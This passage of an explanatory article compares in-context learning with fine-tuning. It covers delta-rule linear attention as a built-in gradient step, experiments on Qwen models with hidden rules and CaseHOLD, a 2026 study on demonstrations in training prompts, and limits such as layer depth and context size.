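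Retrieval showed the opposite pattern. On a test of finding information in texts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87% with the whole text in context and 40% with only the last 2,048 tokens. Gradient steps on the whole text did not help, and the score was 38%. Attention could retrieve details that the gradient steps had not stored in a usable form.

In the models with mostly linear attention, many layers already contain a gradient step by design. Each of these layers keeps a matrix S that maps keys to values and updates it for each token. Apart from a gate, the update is

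S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The bracketed term is the error in retrieving the value v from S with the key k. The update is exactly one gradient step of size β on ½|v − Sk|². If k = (1, 0), v = 1 and β = 1, the first occurrence of the pair changes S from (0, 0) to (1, 0). A second occurrence changes nothing, because the error is now zero. Plain linear attention would add the pair again and return 2 for the same key.

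These layers therefore pass the repetition test, at least for keys and values. But the gradient step does not directly fit a rule for labels, so passing the test doesn't establish how the whole model classifies. Saka argues that this built-in learning explains why further gradient steps add so little. That is plausible, but Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are different model series, so other differences between them may contribute.

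Training on a text can also have a very different effect from putting it in the prompt. Saka tested Qwen3-8B on hidden rules about triples of whole numbers. The score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random triple that fits the rule higher than a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. With the rule in the prompt, the model scored 0.85. After 20 passes of training on the sentence that stated the rule, it could recite the rule perfectly but scored 0.50. Adding the evidence for the rule to the training text did not help.

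Saka trained the same matrices on judgements the model had made with the rule in its prompt. The model then scored 0.86 without the rule, close to the 0.88 it reached in those tests with the rule in the prompt. When trained on correct labels instead, it scored 0.97. How prompting compares with training therefore depends heavily on the training target, even when the information is the same.

Training on labelled demonstrations as text also failed to improve accuracy. With four examples from CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice task about court rulings, accuracy stayed at 58% in Qwen3-4B and went from 73% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B. But demonstrations may not help on this task in any form. Putting them in the prompt changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 69.0% to 66.5%, whereas training on the labels of 1,024 examples raised it to 77.5%.

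### When demonstrations are present during training

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) studied how examples in the context affect what training stores in the parameters. They trained small transformers on four synthetic tasks, varying the number of demonstrations in the training prompts. They then tested the models with demonstrations of either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one.

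On bitwise and string operations, training with more demonstrations made the models depend more on the demonstrations at test time, and the average gradient became smaller. Neither change appeared on modular arithmetic. On a letter-shifting cipher, the only deviation was in dependence, at the longest context. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that on the first two tasks, the demonstrations made it easier to use the context than to store the rule.

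Any use of the demonstrations that lowers the error on the query leaves less error for training to correct. Even a lookup would therefore make the gradients smaller, so smaller gradients are not enough to show that the forward pass had already taken some of the gradient steps.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, with or without eight relevant documents in the prompt. Relevant documents shifted the balance of the gradients from the MLPs towards attention in 19 of 20 combinations of model and subject. They then updated only one type of layer in smaller Qwen3 models. Updating only attention gave better answers with helpful documents but made the models easier to mislead with wrong ones, while updating only the MLPs gave better answers without documents. In these experiments, putting useful information in the prompt during fine-tuning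 taught the models to rely more on prompts and less on stored knowledge.

### Practical limits of the analogy

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning does and can affect everything the model does later. After Saka trained Qwen3-4B on the text of 30 facts, the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, partly because it stopped marking its final answers in the expected format.

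A prompt can also hold only a limited number of examples. Shen and colleagues could fine-tune LLaMA-7B on 512 examples but could not fit that many into its context. Longer contexts raise this limit but don't remove it.

The number of layers limits how many successive corrections one forward pass can make. Suppose each of GPT-3's 96 layers took one gradient step that removed 1% of the remaining error. About 38% of the error would be left at the end, while 1,000 steps of ordinary training at the same rate would leave less than 0.01%. Faster methods need fewer steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use more than one forward pass, but a single pass ends after the last layer even if the error is still large.

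Adding examples to a prompt also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The smaller GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on SST-2 with eight demonstrations than with four until they corrected its threshold. Gradient descent can also overfit and do worse on new items, but with small enough steps it lowers the loss on its training examples, which prompting does not guarantee.
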